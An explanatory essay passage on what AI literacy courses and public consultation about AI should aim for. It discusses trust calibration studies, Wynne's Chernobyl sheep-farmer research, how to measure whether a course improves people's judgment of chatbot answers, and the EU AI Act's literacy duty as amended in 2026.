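People who teach or consult the public about AI disagree about the goal. Some want people to accept the technology. McPhetres and colleagues wanted to increase support for GM food, an aim that is easy to defend when scientists largely agree that the food is safe. The same aim is harder to defend for AI, because experts disagree about its dangers and people who worry less might judge the risks less accurately.

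Tully and colleagues suggest that companies could benefit from designing and marketing AI products for people who know less about AI, and from emphasizing how magical AI seems. They also warn that demystifying AI may make it less appealing. This may be good marketing advice, although it rests on correlations and doesn't apply to tasks that need no human qualities. But in the health experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the people who knew least also trusted chatbots most. A company that followed the advice could end up selling mainly to customers who would struggle to notice its product's mistakes.

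Others want people to judge AI accurately, whether or not this makes them like it more. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that AI literacy recalibrates trust instead of increasing it. It cites a study in which general digital literacy raised trust in medical AI while AI literacy lowered it. It also describes people with moderate AI literacy as the best calibrated and says that the most familiar users may rely on AI too much. Horowitz and Kahn concluded almost the reverse, that people with a little background rely on AI too much. Course designers therefore can't assume that a given amount of teaching will produce good judgment.

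Accuracy is a reasonable aim for questions of fact, but it offers less guidance on disputed forecasts and almost none on values.

A third group wants the public to influence decisions. Critics of the deficit model, such as the sociologist Brian Wynne, argue that it treats people as simply ignorant and overlooks knowledge that experts lack. Wynne studied sheep farmers in northwest England after fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated their land in 1986. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling the sheep to last three weeks, but on some farms they lasted decades. The scientists had relied on data from a different kind of soil, and some of their advice ignored how the farmers grazed their sheep.

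A cashier may know things about theft, impatient customers and faulty scanners that the designers of an AI checkout have missed. If her employer consults her only to win her over, it will probably treat her objections as a sign that she needs more training.

A debate open to everyone can give too much weight to people who already feel strongly, as "GM Nation?" may have done, and a well-chosen jury can still get facts wrong. People who want the public to have influence therefore also have reason to want accurate teaching. Their main difference from people who want the public to accept the technology is that they treat informed opposition as a legitimate result.

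### Designing and judging a course

A fall in fear or a rise in trust is a poor measure of a course's success. A job applicant who learns that an employer's AI software has been rejecting qualified people has good reason to become more worried. A fall in trust is also a poor measure, because people can become more suspicious without becoming better judges of AI risk.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and Colin accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 70 percent of the wrong ones. After one course, he accepts 70 percent of the right answers and 50 percent of the wrong ones. After a different course, he would accept 85 percent of the right answers and 35 percent of the wrong ones. Either way, the share of all answers he accepts falls from 80 to 60 percent, so a questionnaire about trust could make the courses look equally good. But he gets much better at telling right answers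 from wrong ones after the second course, and no better after the first.

Course designers should therefore test people on a mix of good and bad answers and include a comparison group. They should also measure factual knowledge and felt familiarity before and after the course. If Fan and colleagues had included a knowledge test, they could have shown whether players of their game had learned as much as they felt they had.

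The experiment with risk cards suggests teaching specific failures as well as mechanisms. Knowing about a failure is more useful if people also know what to do about it. In a lesson on invented references, for instance, students could look up a few references that a chatbot has given them. They could also first say how confident they are that each one exists, to learn how good their judgment is.

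European employers now have a legal reason to consider such courses. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally required organizations that provide AI systems or use them in their work to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this to a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", on the grounds that strict obligations would not suit every organization and were a burden on smaller companies. According to Digital Policy Alert, the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

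The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This definition is closer to judging AI accurately than to accepting it. But the literacy duty covers staff and others who operate AI on an organization's behalf, not the general public, and employers don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

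The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in its guidance *AI literacy* that the law requires no standardized training or certificate. It recommends that organizations record what they have done, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if it leads to harm. An employer could apparently comply by running a course that leaves staff feeling well informed, without checking what they have learned. A short test would show any gap between how much staff think they learned and how much they did, especially if they had to predict their scores before seeing them.
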